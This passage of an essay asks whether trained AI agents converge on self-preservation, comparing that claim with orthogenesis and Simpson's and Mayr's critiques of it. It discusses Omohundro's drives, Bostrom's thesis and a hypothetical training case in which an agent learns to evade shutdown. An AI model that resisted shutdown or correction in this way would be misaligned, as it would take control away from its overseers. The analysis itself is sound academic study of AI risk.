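# Do Trained AI Agents Converge on Self-Preservation Through an Inner Force? The Orthogenesis Comparison and the Objections of Mayr and Simpson

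## The claim about trained agents and the charge of positing an inner force

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with little else in common can be expected to pursue a few of the same means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, because these means serve so many different final goals. Writers on AI safety apply the thesis to trained agents, which are AI systems that act in an environment and whose behaviour developers have shaped by adjusting the systems' parameters on data or reward. The most relevant application here is to self-preservation, meaning any behaviour that makes a system more likely to keep running or keep its present goals, whether or not the system feels anything.

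The prediction that trained agents will converge on self-preservation resembles in outline an old biological theory called orthogenesis, which held that lineages evolve in a definite direction because of causes inside the organism. In the middle of the twentieth century, the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson used the fossil record to argue against orthogenesis, and the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr objected to its talk of goals. Roughly, they complained that its supporters named a force instead of explaining the causes. A critic could make the same complaint about the prediction for trained agents.

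### Selection, training and orthogenesis

Natural selection is the process by which traits that help organisms survive and reproduce become more common over generations. *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, restates the three conditions to which the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it: individuals in a population differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring inherit them. In a population of pale and dark moths living on dark bark, birds find the pale moths more easily and eat more of them. The dark survivors leave more offspring, and after some generations most of the moths are dark. No moth was trying to become dark, and the population had no inherent tendency to darken. If the bark turned pale, the same process would make pale moths more common. A selection-based explanation therefore has to name the variants, the conditions under which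 some of them did better, and whatever preserved the successful ones.

A neural network is a mathematical function whose output for a given input depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the network receives passages of human text and predicts what comes next. An algorithm compares each prediction with the actual continuation and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. According to Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the resulting network has absorbed human values along with human knowledge. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the network produces answers or takes actions, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a numerical reward, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more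 probable. The scores often come from people's judgements of the answers, and Heylighen describes the effect as suppressing unsatisfactory answers and encouraging valuable ones. The result is a policy, a rule stored in the parameters that maps what the agent observes to what it does. Reward is a quantity in the training procedure, and the finished agent need not want it or even represent it.

Reinforcement learning clearly resembles selection. Attempts vary, some score better than others under the conditions of the task, and the parameter changes retain whatever produced the better ones. Pretraining determines which attempts the network is likely to make before any reward arrives. Unlike biological selection, reinforcement learning usually involves one network rather than a population of parents and offspring, and the algorithm computes a direction for each change, whereas mutation is random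 with respect to its effects. Some methods are closer to biology. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), gives the example of the "league" that DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, its player of the computer game StarCraft II. A selection-based explanation of an agent's behaviour has to specify which behaviour varied, what the reward depended on, and how the updates kept the result, but it does not need a close match with biology.

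Orthogenesis was a rival to natural selection from the late nineteenth century until the middle of the twentieth, when biologists combined selection with genetics. The zoologist Wilhelm Haacke coined the word in 1893, and Theodor Eimer popularized it in 1898 with a book on the impotence of natural selection in forming species. In 1989 the historian Peter Bowler defined orthogenesis as evolution "held to a regular course by forces internal to the organism". According to the theory, internal factors direct variation towards fixed goals, so variation is not random and selection is powerless to change the species' course. Some supporters believed that such a trend could drive a species to extinction. Supporters disagreed about what the internal factors were. The botanist Carl Nägeli wrote of an "inner perfecting principle", while Eimer insisted on physiological causes and rejected vital forces.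 It would therefore be unfair to treat every supporter of orthogenesis as a mystic, and the charge examined below does not depend on doing so.

### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the claim about AI its first well-known form in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in a conference volume in 2008. He described a number of "drives" that "will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design", including drives to self-improvement, to self-protection, and to the acquisition and efficient use of resources. The word "drive" is easy to misread. Omohundro means a tendency that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted", which describes what to expect when designers take no precautions but leaves open what produces the tendency. The philosopher Nick Bostrom still objected, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), that the word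 suggests a psychological tug of the kind that willpower can sometimes resist. He pointed out that most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would normally say that they have a drive to do it.

Omohundro set out his reasoning briefly in a talk of March 2008, whose transcript he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, whether it is built from neural nets, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. He argues that a powerful enough system can change its own software and has a strong reason to improve it, since a gain in efficiency helps at every later moment. In doing so it will try to remove inconsistencies from its preferences, because they waste its resources. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis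 will drive round in circles and never be better off by its own standards. The limit of this process is an agent that acts as if it maximised expected utility, the value it sets on each outcome weighted by how probable it thinks that outcome is.

A chess robot's self-protection follows from its goal of playing chess. It can't play once someone has switched it off, so it ranks actions that let this happen very low and will act to prevent it. Omohundro does use the phrase "force of nature" in the talk, but he applies it to self-improvement, which he illustrates with the eight billion dollars that people spend on improving themselves.

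Bostrom put the matter more cautiously. He calls an instrumental value convergent if attaining it "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across many different final goals and situations. He infers that such values "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". His argument for self-preservation concerns an agent whose final goal extends some way into the future. Such an agent can often make its goal more likely by acting later, so it has a reason now to try to survive, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. Bostrom says only that it would care about surviving to some degree, under a fairly wide range of conditions. He adds that software can copy itself exactly, so the survival of one particular installation may matter little to it, and keeping the same final goals may matter more.

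### Three claims under one name

Discussions of convergence on self-preservation tend to run together three claims that need different support:

- The reason claim: an agent that has a goal, and understands that shutdown would keep it from achieving that goal, has a reason to avoid shutdown.
- The training claim: training will tend to produce agents that avoid shutdown.
- The universal claim: any sufficiently advanced AI will come to avoid shutdown, however its developers trained it.

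Bostrom's argument about the agent with a future-oriented goal supports the reason claim, but his inference about what many intelligent agents will pursue is a prediction. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) divides Bostrom's thesis into two claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain means would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means. Thorstad argues that Goal Pursuit is much harder to establish, because agents have several goals at once and will not always sacrifice the others for one. He writes that money would help him with many of his aims, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Neither claim addresses how agents came by their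 goals, so the training claim needs separate treatment.

More formal work has the same gap. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats a goal as convergent, roughly, if an instrumentally rational agent with randomly generated final goals would be more likely than not to pursue it. The random draw represents an observer's ignorance of what the agent wants, so it favours no outcome in advance and rules out no assignment of values. Developers, however, choose data and rewards, and their choices might make the avoidance of shutdown more common than a random draw would, or much rarer. Tarsney's "default tendency" refers to what most possible goals make it rational to do, which is compatible with almost any history of training.

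Omohundro's phrase "of any design" comes nearest to the universal claim, but he allows that designers can counteract a drive. His definition of an intelligent system also includes a goal and a tendency to choose the actions most likely to achieve it. If his claim covers only systems that fit this definition, "any design" means any design that produces a goal-directed planner, and the hard part is showing that training produces one.

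### The charge

An inner-force explanation attributes a trend to a directional tendency in the thing itself, without independently explaining how the tendency works or arose. Suppose a palaeontologist finds that a lineage grew larger over ten million years and explains this by the lineage's tendency to grow larger. The explanation adds nothing to the observation, because nobody could use it to work out when the growth should stop, which other lineages should share it, or what evidence would count against it.

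The comparison between this kind of explanation and the convergence claim is this report's own, and no published work appears to have drawn it in the same form. Five discussions come closest. Boudry and Friederich find teleological assumptions in older predictions about the evolution of machines. Dan Hendrycks, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), contrasts "fitness convergence" with instrumental convergence. Heylighen discusses inner drives in organisms. Fourie, in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (2025), traces instrumental goals to ends that people impose on artefacts. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) contrasts an organism's intrinsic drive to survive with an AI's extrinsic goal.

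The charge against the universal claim is that it explains a trend by a tendency towards that trend. A defender who is asked why agents with different architectures and training should all avoid shutdown answers that advanced AI tends towards self-preservation. The defender cannot attribute this tendency to any particular kind of training, because the claim covers every kind. The tendency would have to come from intelligence or agency itself, and until someone describes how either produces it, the answer only restates the prediction.

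The claim about trained agents is open to the same charge when the person making it gives no mechanism. For example, an agent might earn reward for each delivery it completes in a simulated warehouse, where an operator sometimes switches it off partway through. In some attempts, the agent happens to move out of the operator's reach. If it completes more deliveries in those attempts, the training updates will make such moves more frequent. This explanation is based on selection, and an experimenter could test it by removing the switch from the simulation or by giving interrupted runs full reward. Another agent might never encounter a shutdown in training, so no difference in reward could have directly favoured avoiding one. Predicting that this agent will avoid shutdown anyway requires a further step, perhaps an argument that training gave it lasting goals and enough understanding to see what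 shutdown would do to them. Someone who omits that step and says that training just tends this way has named the result without explaining it.

Omohundro's proviso, "unless explicitly counteracted", makes it more important to supply that step. When an agent lets its operator shut it down, a defender of convergence can always reply that something counteracted the tendency. That reply is good if the defender can independently identify what counteracted the tendency, such as a reward for complying with shutdown. If the only evidence for such a cause is that the agent complied, no behaviour could count against the claim.

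The charge of positing an inner force is not an objection to causes inside the agent. A trained agent's behaviour has immediate causes partly in its parameters, just as an animal's has in its body. Heylighen describes an internal drive in organisms to maintain, repair and reproduce themselves, but he escapes the charge because he explains where the drive came from: natural selection eliminated the variants that were too poor at surviving and reproducing. He denies that language models have any such drive, since their goals come from their users' prompts. Whether he is right about that is a separate question from the charge, which is about whether anyone has explained the drive.

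The reason claim, by contrast, is a conditional about means and ends, like the statement that a person who wants to cross a river has a reason to look for a bridge. It does not describe a trend, so it leaves no trend for a hidden tendency to explain. When it is used to explain what a particular agent did, it refers to the agent's goal and its understanding of the situation, and neither is a tendency towards self-preservation. Omohundro's robot, for example, resists being turned off because its goal is to play chess.

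The reason claim also doesn't need a history of selection for survival. Carlsmith considers the objection that humans seek power only because evolution often selected for it, and that AI systems will not share that past. He replies that some versions of this objection neglect the argument from instrumental convergence. He takes more seriously the version that developers may find it isn't so hard to train out power-seeking, since they are actively trying to and evolution never was.

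One can still dispute the reason claim, or doubt that a given trained system has goals in the required sense. Even if the claim is true, we can't infer from it alone how many trained agents will meet its condition. But a defender of the training claim can use it to argue that if training produces agents that have lasting goals and understand shutdown, those agents will have a reason to avoid being shut down, and nobody has to posit a separate drive. The defender then needs evidence that training does produce such agents, and that the reason is strong enough to outweigh whatever else they were trained to do.

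## The fossil trends behind orthogenesis and Simpson's case against it

Supporters of orthogenesis began with fossil evidence that many of their opponents accepted. When palaeontologists arrange specimens by age, they often see a trait change in the same direction through successive rock layers. The theory rested mainly on three observations. Closely related groups had acquired the same traits independently. Some traits seemed to have grown past the point of usefulness, as if selection did not control them. And organisms varied readily in some respects but hardly at all in others, so a lineage seemed able to evolve in only a few directions.

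The fossil trends don't identify a cause, and supporters of orthogenesis proposed very different ones. Simpson's objections weaken some of their theories much more than others. The differences also matter for trained agents, because evidence against a built-in drive towards self-preservation may not rule out a bias that agents share because developers trained them on similar data.

### From a perfecting principle to limits on variation

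Nägeli located his perfecting principle in the "idioplasm", his name for the substance that carries heredity. In his 1884 book he argued that the idioplasm programmed variation from within and that many evolutionary changes had no adaptive value. Darwin had already treated Nägeli's earlier work as a serious challenge, replying that there must be "some efficient cause for each slight ...", but without knowledge of genetics he couldn't specify the cause. Naming a material carrier of heredity doesn't explain why changes in it should add up to improvement, and on that point Nägeli's theory comes close to an inner-force explanation.

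Eimer studied the colours of butterflies and concluded that trends in them had no adaptive significance. He attributed the trends to laws of organic growth and to the inheritance of characteristics that parents had acquired during their lives. His theory was easier to test than Nägeli's because experiments could contradict its claim about inheritance, and later genetics did so.

Henry Fairfield Osborn, of the American Museum of Natural History, worked from long series of fossil mammals. His best-known case was the titanotheres, extinct relatives of the horse that looked more like rhinoceroses. In separate titanothere lineages, horns began as slight swellings on the skull and then grew larger. Osborn inferred that heredity had prepared the way for horns before they were of any use. In 1934 he named his theory "aristogenesis", which critics took to mean that organisms strive for perfection.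 But Osborn counted natural selection among several causes of evolutionary trends, and Simpson acknowledged that his theory was not vitalist.

William Berryman Scott, a palaeontologist at Princeton, explained fossil trends more by limits on variation than by a force. In an 1891 paper he described how the premolars of fossil horses took on the shape of molars one after another, while the face and limbs lengthened and the side toes shrank. He thought the existing structure of a lineage left it few ways to vary, and wrote of "the limited plasticity of the mammals". Closely related lineages would share these limits and so tend to change in similar ways, which he called parallelism. A lineage that could vary so little might die out if its environment changed suddenly.

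Scott thought that an established direction could end. In the early relatives of deer and cattle, for example, the upper canine teeth grew steadily larger. Hornless deer such as the musk deer still have large upper canines, but in the groups that developed antlers or horns these teeth shrank and sometimes disappeared. Scott also thought that natural selection helped control the results. His version involves nothing mystical, and biologists could check one of its claims without fossils, by looking at how living members of a group vary.

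By the late 1930s, critics and supporters could mean different things by "orthogenesis". Robert Griggs defended it as the observation that evolution follows definite trends in *The course of evolution*, a talk to palaeontologists in Washington published in 1939. He reported the complaint that the theory "substitutes a name for an explanation" and agreed that any supporter who did this deserved contempt. But he thought it unreasonable to dismiss a trend because nobody knew its cause. By that standard, he argued, biologists would have to stop discussing evolution itself, since they knew little about its causes either.

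Griggs was right that a trend can be real before anyone has explained it, but his evidence for particular trends was weaker. He noted, for example, that a lamprey may have 400 vertebrae, a cod 52 and a human 33, and that the lancelet, a small fish-like animal, has a hundred or more gill arches where most adult fish have four. He warned that these series were not lines of descent, and assumed only that the ancestors of the later forms had passed through similar stages. But sorting living species by the number of their parts will always produce a sequence that runs in one direction. To show that a lineage changed in that direction, one needs its fossils and a reliable account of which species descended from which.

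### Schindewolf's arguments for an internal cause

The German palaeontologist Otto Schindewolf gave the structural version its most developed form in his 1950 book *Grundfragen der Paläontologie*, six years after Simpson's first book on the subject. One of his examples was the hardened forewing that protects a beetle's hind wings. The earliest flying insects had four similar wings that did not fold. Their descendants in the Carboniferous period could fold the wings back over the abdomen, and in the Permian five or six lineages arose from these, including beetles and cockroaches. According to Schindewolf, the forewings hardened independently in each lineage. He also described three lineages of *Clymenia*, an extinct shelled relative of the squid, in which a round shell became triangular.

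Schindewolf's explanation was that an organism's development could change substantially only in its early, embryonic stages, and that every change to an organ narrowed the possibilities for later changes. He also thought that related lineages inherited matching genes, which allowed them to evolve in only a limited number of directions. Natural selection had a small part in his theory, affecting "only the most superficial layer of characters", such as the final adjustments to an existing type of animal.

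He gave three reasons for rejecting an external cause:

- The same change occurred in very different environments and in widely separated places.
- It occurred at different times. One group of amphibians, the phyllospondyls, had reached a stage of skull evolution by the Permian that another group, the labyrinthodonts, reached only in the Triassic.
- It occurred only among close relatives. Other groups that lived at the same time and under the same influences changed in different ways.

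The variety of environments is weaker evidence against selection than it looks. Two places can differ in climate and vegetation and still favour the same trait. Hard forewings could protect both an insect that crawls under bark and one that crawls among stones. To rule out selection, Schindewolf needed to show that the trait brought no common advantage in the places where it appeared, not just that the places differed.

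The differences in timing rule out a single worldwide event that changed every lineage at once, but selection doesn't require one. It can act on each lineage whenever useful variants and suitable conditions occur together. The delay is also hard to explain by a purely internal cause. If both groups of amphibians inherited the same directing factor from a common ancestor, something else must explain why one took so much longer to respond to it.

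Schindewolf's point about close relatives is harder to answer. If outside conditions were enough to produce a change, unrelated animals in those conditions should often show it too. Simpson replied in *The Major Features of Evolution* (1953) that they often do. He cited convergence, in which distantly related lineages develop similar structures because selection favours them. Dolphins and the extinct reptiles called ichthyosaurs are a familiar example, since both evolved a fish-like shape from land-dwelling ancestors. Such cases refute the claim that only close relatives come to resemble each other.

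They do not explain why close relatives would do so more often, if that is the case. A shared starting point is a likely reason. Animals with similar genes and anatomy tend to produce similar variants, so the same selection will often have the same result. The organism's internal makeup is then part of the explanation, without being a force that drives evolution. Similarly, if several AI models from the same family avoided shutdown, the cause might be something they all learned from the same training data. Their shared behavior would then tell us little about advanced AI of other designs.

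### The horse series

Simpson discussed orthogenesis at length in *Tempo and Mode in Evolution* (1944), and he chose the horse because it was the example biologists cited most often. The American palaeontologist O. C. Marsh described a sequence of fossil horses in the 1870s. According to TalkOrigins, a website on the evidence for evolution, T. H. Huxley made the sequence famous, and the American Museum of Natural History later built a well-known exhibit around such fossils. The series covered some 55 million years, from a small animal with several toes, now called *Hyracotherium*, to the living genus *Equus*.

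Many traits appeared to move together along this line. *Long-term morphological trends in the evolution of the Equidae* (Carr, 2005) lists larger size, a longer face, a deeper lower jaw, complex ridges on the grinding teeth, a larger hoof, a longer central foot bone and the loss of the side toes. Griggs thought that anyone who credited these changes to selection took on the heavy burden of showing that every slight reduction in the side toes gave the animal an advantage large enough to affect survival.

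The straight line came partly from the choice of which fossils to include. In 1907 J. W. Gidley published a diagram in which subfamilies of horses branched and overlapped in time, and W. D. Matthew drew many more overlapping lineages in 1930. The Hooper Museum's *Simpson's Phylogeny of the Horse* identifies Ruben Stirton's 1940 tree of the family as the first with no main line of descent. Simpson published a simplified version in 1951, which became better known. Others had already shown that horse evolution branched, and Simpson's contribution was to work out what the branching implied for theories of direction in evolution.

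In a branching tree, anyone can pick a living species and trace its ancestors back to the root. The result is always a single line, whatever the other branches did. All living horses belong to *Equus*, which is large and has one functional toe on each foot. If the only survivors had been small three-toed browsers, a museum could have built an equally convincing series that led to them. A few genera show how differently the supposed trends combined:

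| Genus | Toes | Cheek teeth | Body size |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hypohippus* | Three | Low-crowned, suited to leaves | Large |
| *Archaeohippus* | Three | Low-crowned | Small, with larger ancestors |
| *Nannippus* | Three | High-crowned, suited to abrasive food | Small, with larger ancestors |
| *Equus* | One | High-crowned | Large |

These combinations are hard to reconcile with a single tendency that carried the whole animal towards the modern horse. Horse lineages could grow larger without evolving high-crowned teeth, and could evolve those teeth while keeping their side toes. *A Horse is a Horse, Of Course, Of Course*, from the National Center for Science Education, adds that three-toed and one-toed horses lived at the same time.

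*Hypohippus* belonged to a branch that adapted to forests, where its members apparently ate softer food and walked on softer ground with spreading toes. *The Science of Life*, a popular account of biology from around 1930 by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, described at least ten species in this branch, but still called the animals "a line of quitters" that had abandoned the open plains, "the goal of their race". Huxley later became one of the leading defenders of natural selection. The passage illustrates how easily a writer who knows about the side branches can still treat the surviving one as the goal.

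Later measurements gave Simpson's case more precise support. In 1986 the palaeontologist Bruce MacFadden estimated the body mass of 40 species of fossil horse. He used living species of *Equus* of known mass to work out how mass depended on tooth and bone measurements, then applied the equations to the fossils. From about 57 to 25 million years ago, body mass stayed between roughly 25 and 50 kilograms. Horses spread over a much wider range of sizes only after that.

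MacFadden also calculated rates of change between ancestral and descendant species, measured in darwins. One darwin is a change by a factor of about 2.7 in a million years. In the earlier period the rates were between 0.003 and 0.04 darwins, so the fastest was about 4 per cent per million years. If a lineage had grown at that rate for the full 32 million years, its mass would have more than tripled, but the horses of the period stayed within a twofold range.

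A constant internal tendency towards larger size cannot explain this. Its defender could reply that the tendency was dormant for the first half of the family's history, but that helps only if independent evidence shows what activated it. If a change in food or vegetation did, then the environment explains much of the trend.

According to the Hooper Museum, the trends to larger size, longer limbs, fewer toes and longer teeth also occurred at different times and rates. They appeared in many horse lineages, but some lineages lacked them. Schwartz (1999), in *A New Look at the Origin of Species*, reports Simpson's calculation that if at least 15 million generations separated *Hyracotherium* from *Equus*, about 1.5 million relevant mutations must have occurred in that time. Simpson argued that the fossil record generally showed gradual change, but he also believed that horses had at times evolved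 quickly.

Simpson then had to say what selection had favoured. He connected larger brains with intelligence, changes in the limbs and feet with speed and efficient movement, and changes in the molars with chewing. His account of the teeth is the most persuasive, because abrasive food wears teeth down and an animal with taller ones can keep eating for longer. His explanation of the brain is much looser. Neither explanation meets Griggs's demand for an advantage at every step. That demand was too strict, since a trait can drift or change along with another for part of its history, but a selection-based explanation still needs more than a plausible use for the finished organ.

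### Momentum and overgrown organs

Some palaeontologists believed that a lineage could build up momentum and carry a trait past its useful size, even to the point of extinction. In 1928 Othenio Abel wrote of a law of inertia in evolution, and Simpson called his chapter on directed trends "Inertia, Trend, and Momentum". The comparison with physics is misleading because a moving ball keeps its velocity until something acts on it, while an animal inherits genes and a developmental system, and ordinary heredity keeps no record of how fast or in which direction its ancestors were changing.

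Simpson thought heredity did produce something like inertia, in the ordinary sense of resistance to change. He observed that even in a lineage with a steady trend, each animal resembles its parents in thousands of characters and differs significantly in only a few. Any new feature has to work with the existing structures. This limits the possible changes and can make a lineage's history look smooth, but it doesn't push an organ to keep growing once growth has become harmful.

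In *The Meaning of Evolution* (1949), Simpson examined the cases that supporters of momentum cited most often. They claimed that the canine teeth of sabre-toothed cats grew longer until they were a handicap. He replied that canine length varied widely between groups and showed no steady increase over time, and that each species could use the teeth it had. If he was right about the measurements, there was no trend toward longer canines to attribute to momentum.

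Another popular story concerned *Gryphaea*, an extinct oyster whose shell supposedly coiled more and more tightly until it could no longer open and the oyster died out. Simpson suggested that the coiled shape helped the oyster rest on soft mud, and saw no good reason to think that coiling had become harmful. Anthony Hallam later measured British Jurassic specimens and found that, in the lineage he studied, the shells became larger, broader and less tightly coiled over time. Simpson had therefore offered an adaptive explanation for a trend that, at least in this lineage, ran the other way. Hallam's finding helps Simpson's case against momentum, but it also shows how easy it is to explain a trend as useful before checking that it happened.

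The most famous case was the Irish elk, a giant deer whose antlers could span more than three metres. Supporters of orthogenesis imagined the antlers growing until the animal could no longer carry them. Simpson argued that the antlers were in proportion to the deer's large body and that it could have used them in fighting or defence.

His point about proportion depends on how the parts of an animal grow relative to one another, which Julian Huxley had described with the equation *y* = *bx*ᵏ, where *x* is body size, *y* is organ size, and *b* and *k* are constants. If *k* is 1, the organ keeps the same proportion at every body size, but if *k* is greater than 1, the organ is disproportionately large in larger animals. Selection for a bigger body can then produce enormous antlers even if selection does not favour larger antlers. In his 1945 classification of mammals, Simpson used the same idea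 to explain why related lineages so often develop similar proportions. They inherit the same growth relations, so the same parts become exaggerated when they evolve larger bodies.

Stephen Jay Gould tested the idea on the Irish elk by measuring dozens of skulls and sets of antlers for a study published in 1974. He returned to the animal in "The Misnamed, Mistreated, and Misunderstood Irish Elk", an essay in *Ever Since Darwin* (1977). Judging body size from the skulls, he found that antler size increased about two and a half times as fast as body size from smaller to larger males. If we read this rate as the exponent *k*, a stag whose skull was 10 per cent longer would have had antlers about 27 per cent larger. Antler and body growth were therefore strongly correlated, and the antlers did not need momentum to become so large.

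The correlation does not show which trait selection acted on. Selection for larger bodies might have enlarged the antlers too, or females and rival males might have responded to the antlers, with larger bodies evolving to support them. Gould favoured the view that the antlers were themselves useful for display, since their broad surfaces faced forwards when the stag looked straight ahead and it could show them without twisting its head. He attributed the deer's disappearance from Ireland to a return of cold conditions at the end of the last ice age. On this view, Simpson was right that the antlers were useful but overemphasised combat.

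Simpson found the horns of the titanotheres more difficult to explain. In 1944 he treated them as the only real evidence for orthogenesis, because horns developed in several lineages from a slight swelling on the skull that had no obvious use. He later argued that selection could have worked on small variations from the start. Another possibility is that horn growth was correlated with body size. If horns appeared only above a certain size, several lineages that inherited the same growth pattern could each have developed them as they evolved larger bodies. This explanation replaces the force with a mechanism that researchers can measure, but the mechanism is partly internal, so Scott or Schindewolf could have accepted it without much difficulty.

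### Orthoselection as the alternative

Simpson accepted that lineages often change in one direction for a long time. He wrote in 1944 that "some degree of rectilinearity is common in evolution", and was willing to use the word orthogenesis to describe the pattern. He divided the explanations into three groups. The first relied on the environment's direct effect on organisms and the inheritance of acquired changes. The second relied on a direction inherent in the organism, which he thought usually involved "an element of predestination". The third, which he favored, was orthoselection, the German zoologist Ludwig Plate's term for a sustained trend produced by selection that keeps the same direction.

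Suppose a population of horses lives where much of the food is abrasive. Individuals with slightly taller teeth can feed for more years, so they leave more offspring, and average tooth height increases. If the food stays abrasive, the next generation faces similar selection and the trend continues. The trend requires only that the genes are inherited and the conditions persist. It should weaken when taller teeth stop being an advantage, and horses that eat soft leaves should not share it. Orthoselection therefore accounts for both the steady trends in the fossil record and the branches that evolved in other directions.

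Simpson also used the distribution of straight trends as evidence. He thought they were most common in large populations that evolved at moderate rates while their way of life remained stable, and were not typical of evolution as a whole. An inherent tendency to evolve in a straight line should have produced such trends much more widely, whereas steady selection would produce them mainly where conditions stayed steady. This is a better argument than a list of exceptions because it uses the cases where the trend is present as well as those where it is absent.

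It is less effective against Schindewolf, who also did not expect directed change at every stage. He believed that major types of animal arose abruptly and that long, directed trends came in the more settled period that followed. Both men could therefore expect straight trends within an established way of life. Fossil patterns alone would not show whether such a trend came from stable selection or from a structure that had become harder to alter. One would also need evidence about the conditions and the variants available.

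The same requirement applies to orthoselection. A palaeontologist who infers a constant selection pressure only from the constant trend has only replaced one label with another. The account of horse teeth avoids this problem to the extent that fossil plants, soils and scratches on the teeth provide independent evidence of diet. Simpson wasn't always so careful. By 1949 he was arguing that adaptation must have directed some trends and that "it could be adaptation" in all the rest. The second claim shows only that selection is a possible explanation.

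Experimenters can inspect and change an AI agent's reward rule, as in the warehouse example, whereas palaeontologists have no such record of past selection and cannot rerun the history of the horse. Someone who explains an agent's avoidance of shutdown by selection in training can therefore meet a higher standard than Simpson could, and needs to do more than say that avoiding shutdown could have been useful.

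### What irregular trends rule out

Simpson's evidence is very strong against a constant force that moves a whole lineage towards one end. Such a force should produce similar changes in every branch at a fairly steady rate, and size should not increase in one branch while it falls in another. Horse fossils contradict all of these expectations. A supporter of orthogenesis could propose other forces that sometimes cancel the first, but these would need independent evidence, as do the causes that supposedly counteract Omohundro's drives.

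An internal constraint, by contrast, limits the changes available to a lineage but need not determine which of them will occur, or when. If a lineage could lose toes easily but regain them only with great difficulty, its history would include long periods without change, some branches that lost toes and others that kept them, and few or no returns to the earlier number. Reversals in the trait itself would be evidence against such a constraint, but an irregular rate of change would not. Some horses became smaller, so their anatomy did not restrict body size to increases, but this is not evidence about whether a fully lost toe could return.

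The horse series is therefore much weaker evidence against Scott's view than against Nägeli's. Scott had already accepted that lineages could change direction and that selection was part of the process. Refuting him would require direct evidence about variation, for example that related animals regularly produce variants in many directions and that selection removes most of them. Evidence about finished AI models has a similar limitation. If some models resist shutdown and others accept it, no constant drive controls the behaviour of all of them. But pretraining might still make resistance much easier to produce than some other behaviours, and only a comparison of different kinds of training could measure that.

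Simpson's position on internal limits shifted. In 1944 he thought it inconceivable that mutations occurred equally often in every direction, and he believed that a species' existing genetic make-up strongly restricted its evolution. He still considered selection decisive, since he expected that a trend driven by mutation alone would usually make an organism worse. By 1953 he put more weight on selection and described the limits mainly as a matter of which mutations happened to arise. He suggested that some hornless rhinoceroses might have benefited from horns, but the necessary mutation never appeared. He thought mutation could direct evolution by itself only if it were strongly biased and frequent enough to overcome selection. He doubted that this was common but did not rule it out in particular cases.

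## Internal bias without an inner force

A lineage can keep changing in the same direction because of an internal bias, even if no inner force pushes it that way. Some variants arise more often than others for ordinary chemical or developmental reasons, and selection can only work on the variants that arise. Simpson allowed for such biased variation in 1953 but doubted that it often decided the direction of evolution. Biologists have since worked out when it can and tested the answer in bacteria and viruses. A similar bias could explain why several AI models avoid shutdown, even if they have no built-in drive to do so and were not rewarded for staying switched on.

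### Parallelism and convergence

Scott, the Princeton palaeontologist who wrote of the limited plasticity of mammals, gave biologists the terms parallelism and convergence for resemblances that evolve independently. In 1896 he defined parallelism as "the independent acquisition of similar structure in forms which are themselves nearly related". Convergence is the independent appearance of similar traits in distant relatives. Scott attributed parallelism to limits on variation shared by related lineages, and convergence to the inheritance of acquired characteristics. Later biologists attributed convergence to similar selection instead, but still associated parallelism with shared internal structure.

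Real cases often involve both similar selection and shared ancestry. Milkweed and its relatives produce toxins that attack the sodium pump, a protein in animal cells. Monarch butterflies and some other insects can eat these plants because their pumps have changed. Stoltzfus and McCandlish (2017), in *Mutational Biases Influence Parallel Adaptation*, count three separate occasions on which insects evolved the same replacement for one building block of the protein, at position 111. The same replacement evolved four more times among mammals, lizards and snakes that eat poisonous plants, insects or toads. Similar poisons favoured the change in animals as distantly related as butterflies and snakes, which suggests convergence. Shared ancestry also matters, because all these animals inherited versions of one protein and a limited number of changes make it resistant.

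### What Simpson kept

Simpson needed an explanation of parallelism because he saw so much of it in fossil mammals. In his 1945 classification, he explained it by both shared growth relations and matching genes, which related lineages inherit and which tend to mutate in the same ways. He added that relatives often keep similar habits, so selection acts on them in similar ways. He admitted that there is no sharp line between parallelism and convergence.

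A year later Simpson and Otto Haas considered defining parallelism as a resemblance with a common genetic basis that becomes visible only after the lineages have separated. They instead chose a purely geometrical definition, in which parallel lineages are those that change in the same direction, and recorded that Simpson agreed "very reluctantly". By 1961 he had returned to a definition that mentioned causes, writing that parallel changes develop "on the basis of, or channeled by, characteristics of that ancestry".

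On a revisionist reading, Simpson was himself an orthogeneticist, because he rejected the word "orthogenesis" but kept the idea and called it parallelism. There is good textual evidence that the two ideas overlap. In 1961 he wrote that the structure of an ancestral group "inevitably restricts the lines of possible evolutionary change", which Scott could have written seventy years earlier. He also thought that recurrent mutations in matching genes strengthened the tendency toward parallel evolution, and Schindewolf had relied on such genes too.

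Calling Simpson an orthogeneticist still goes too far. He never denied that trends occur or that ancestry limits variation. He objected to the claim that selection had little control over where a trend went, and in 1961 he still named selection among the causes of parallelism. If "orthogenesis" covers every view that ancestry limits variation, most biologists today accept it, and the word no longer identifies Eimer's theory. In a 1967 passage quoted in *Understanding bias in the introduction of variation as an evolutionary cause* (Stoltzfus, 2018), Simpson was still dismissing "the vagueness of inherent tendencies, vital urges, or cosmic goals, without known mechanism". Matching genes that mutate alike differ from these because they provide at least the beginning of a mechanism.

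The revisionist reading exposes a gap in Simpson's position. He could say that related lineages tended to produce the same mutations, but by his own 1953 argument, this tendency should rarely have affected the outcome when selection was at work.

### How a bias can decide between two improvements

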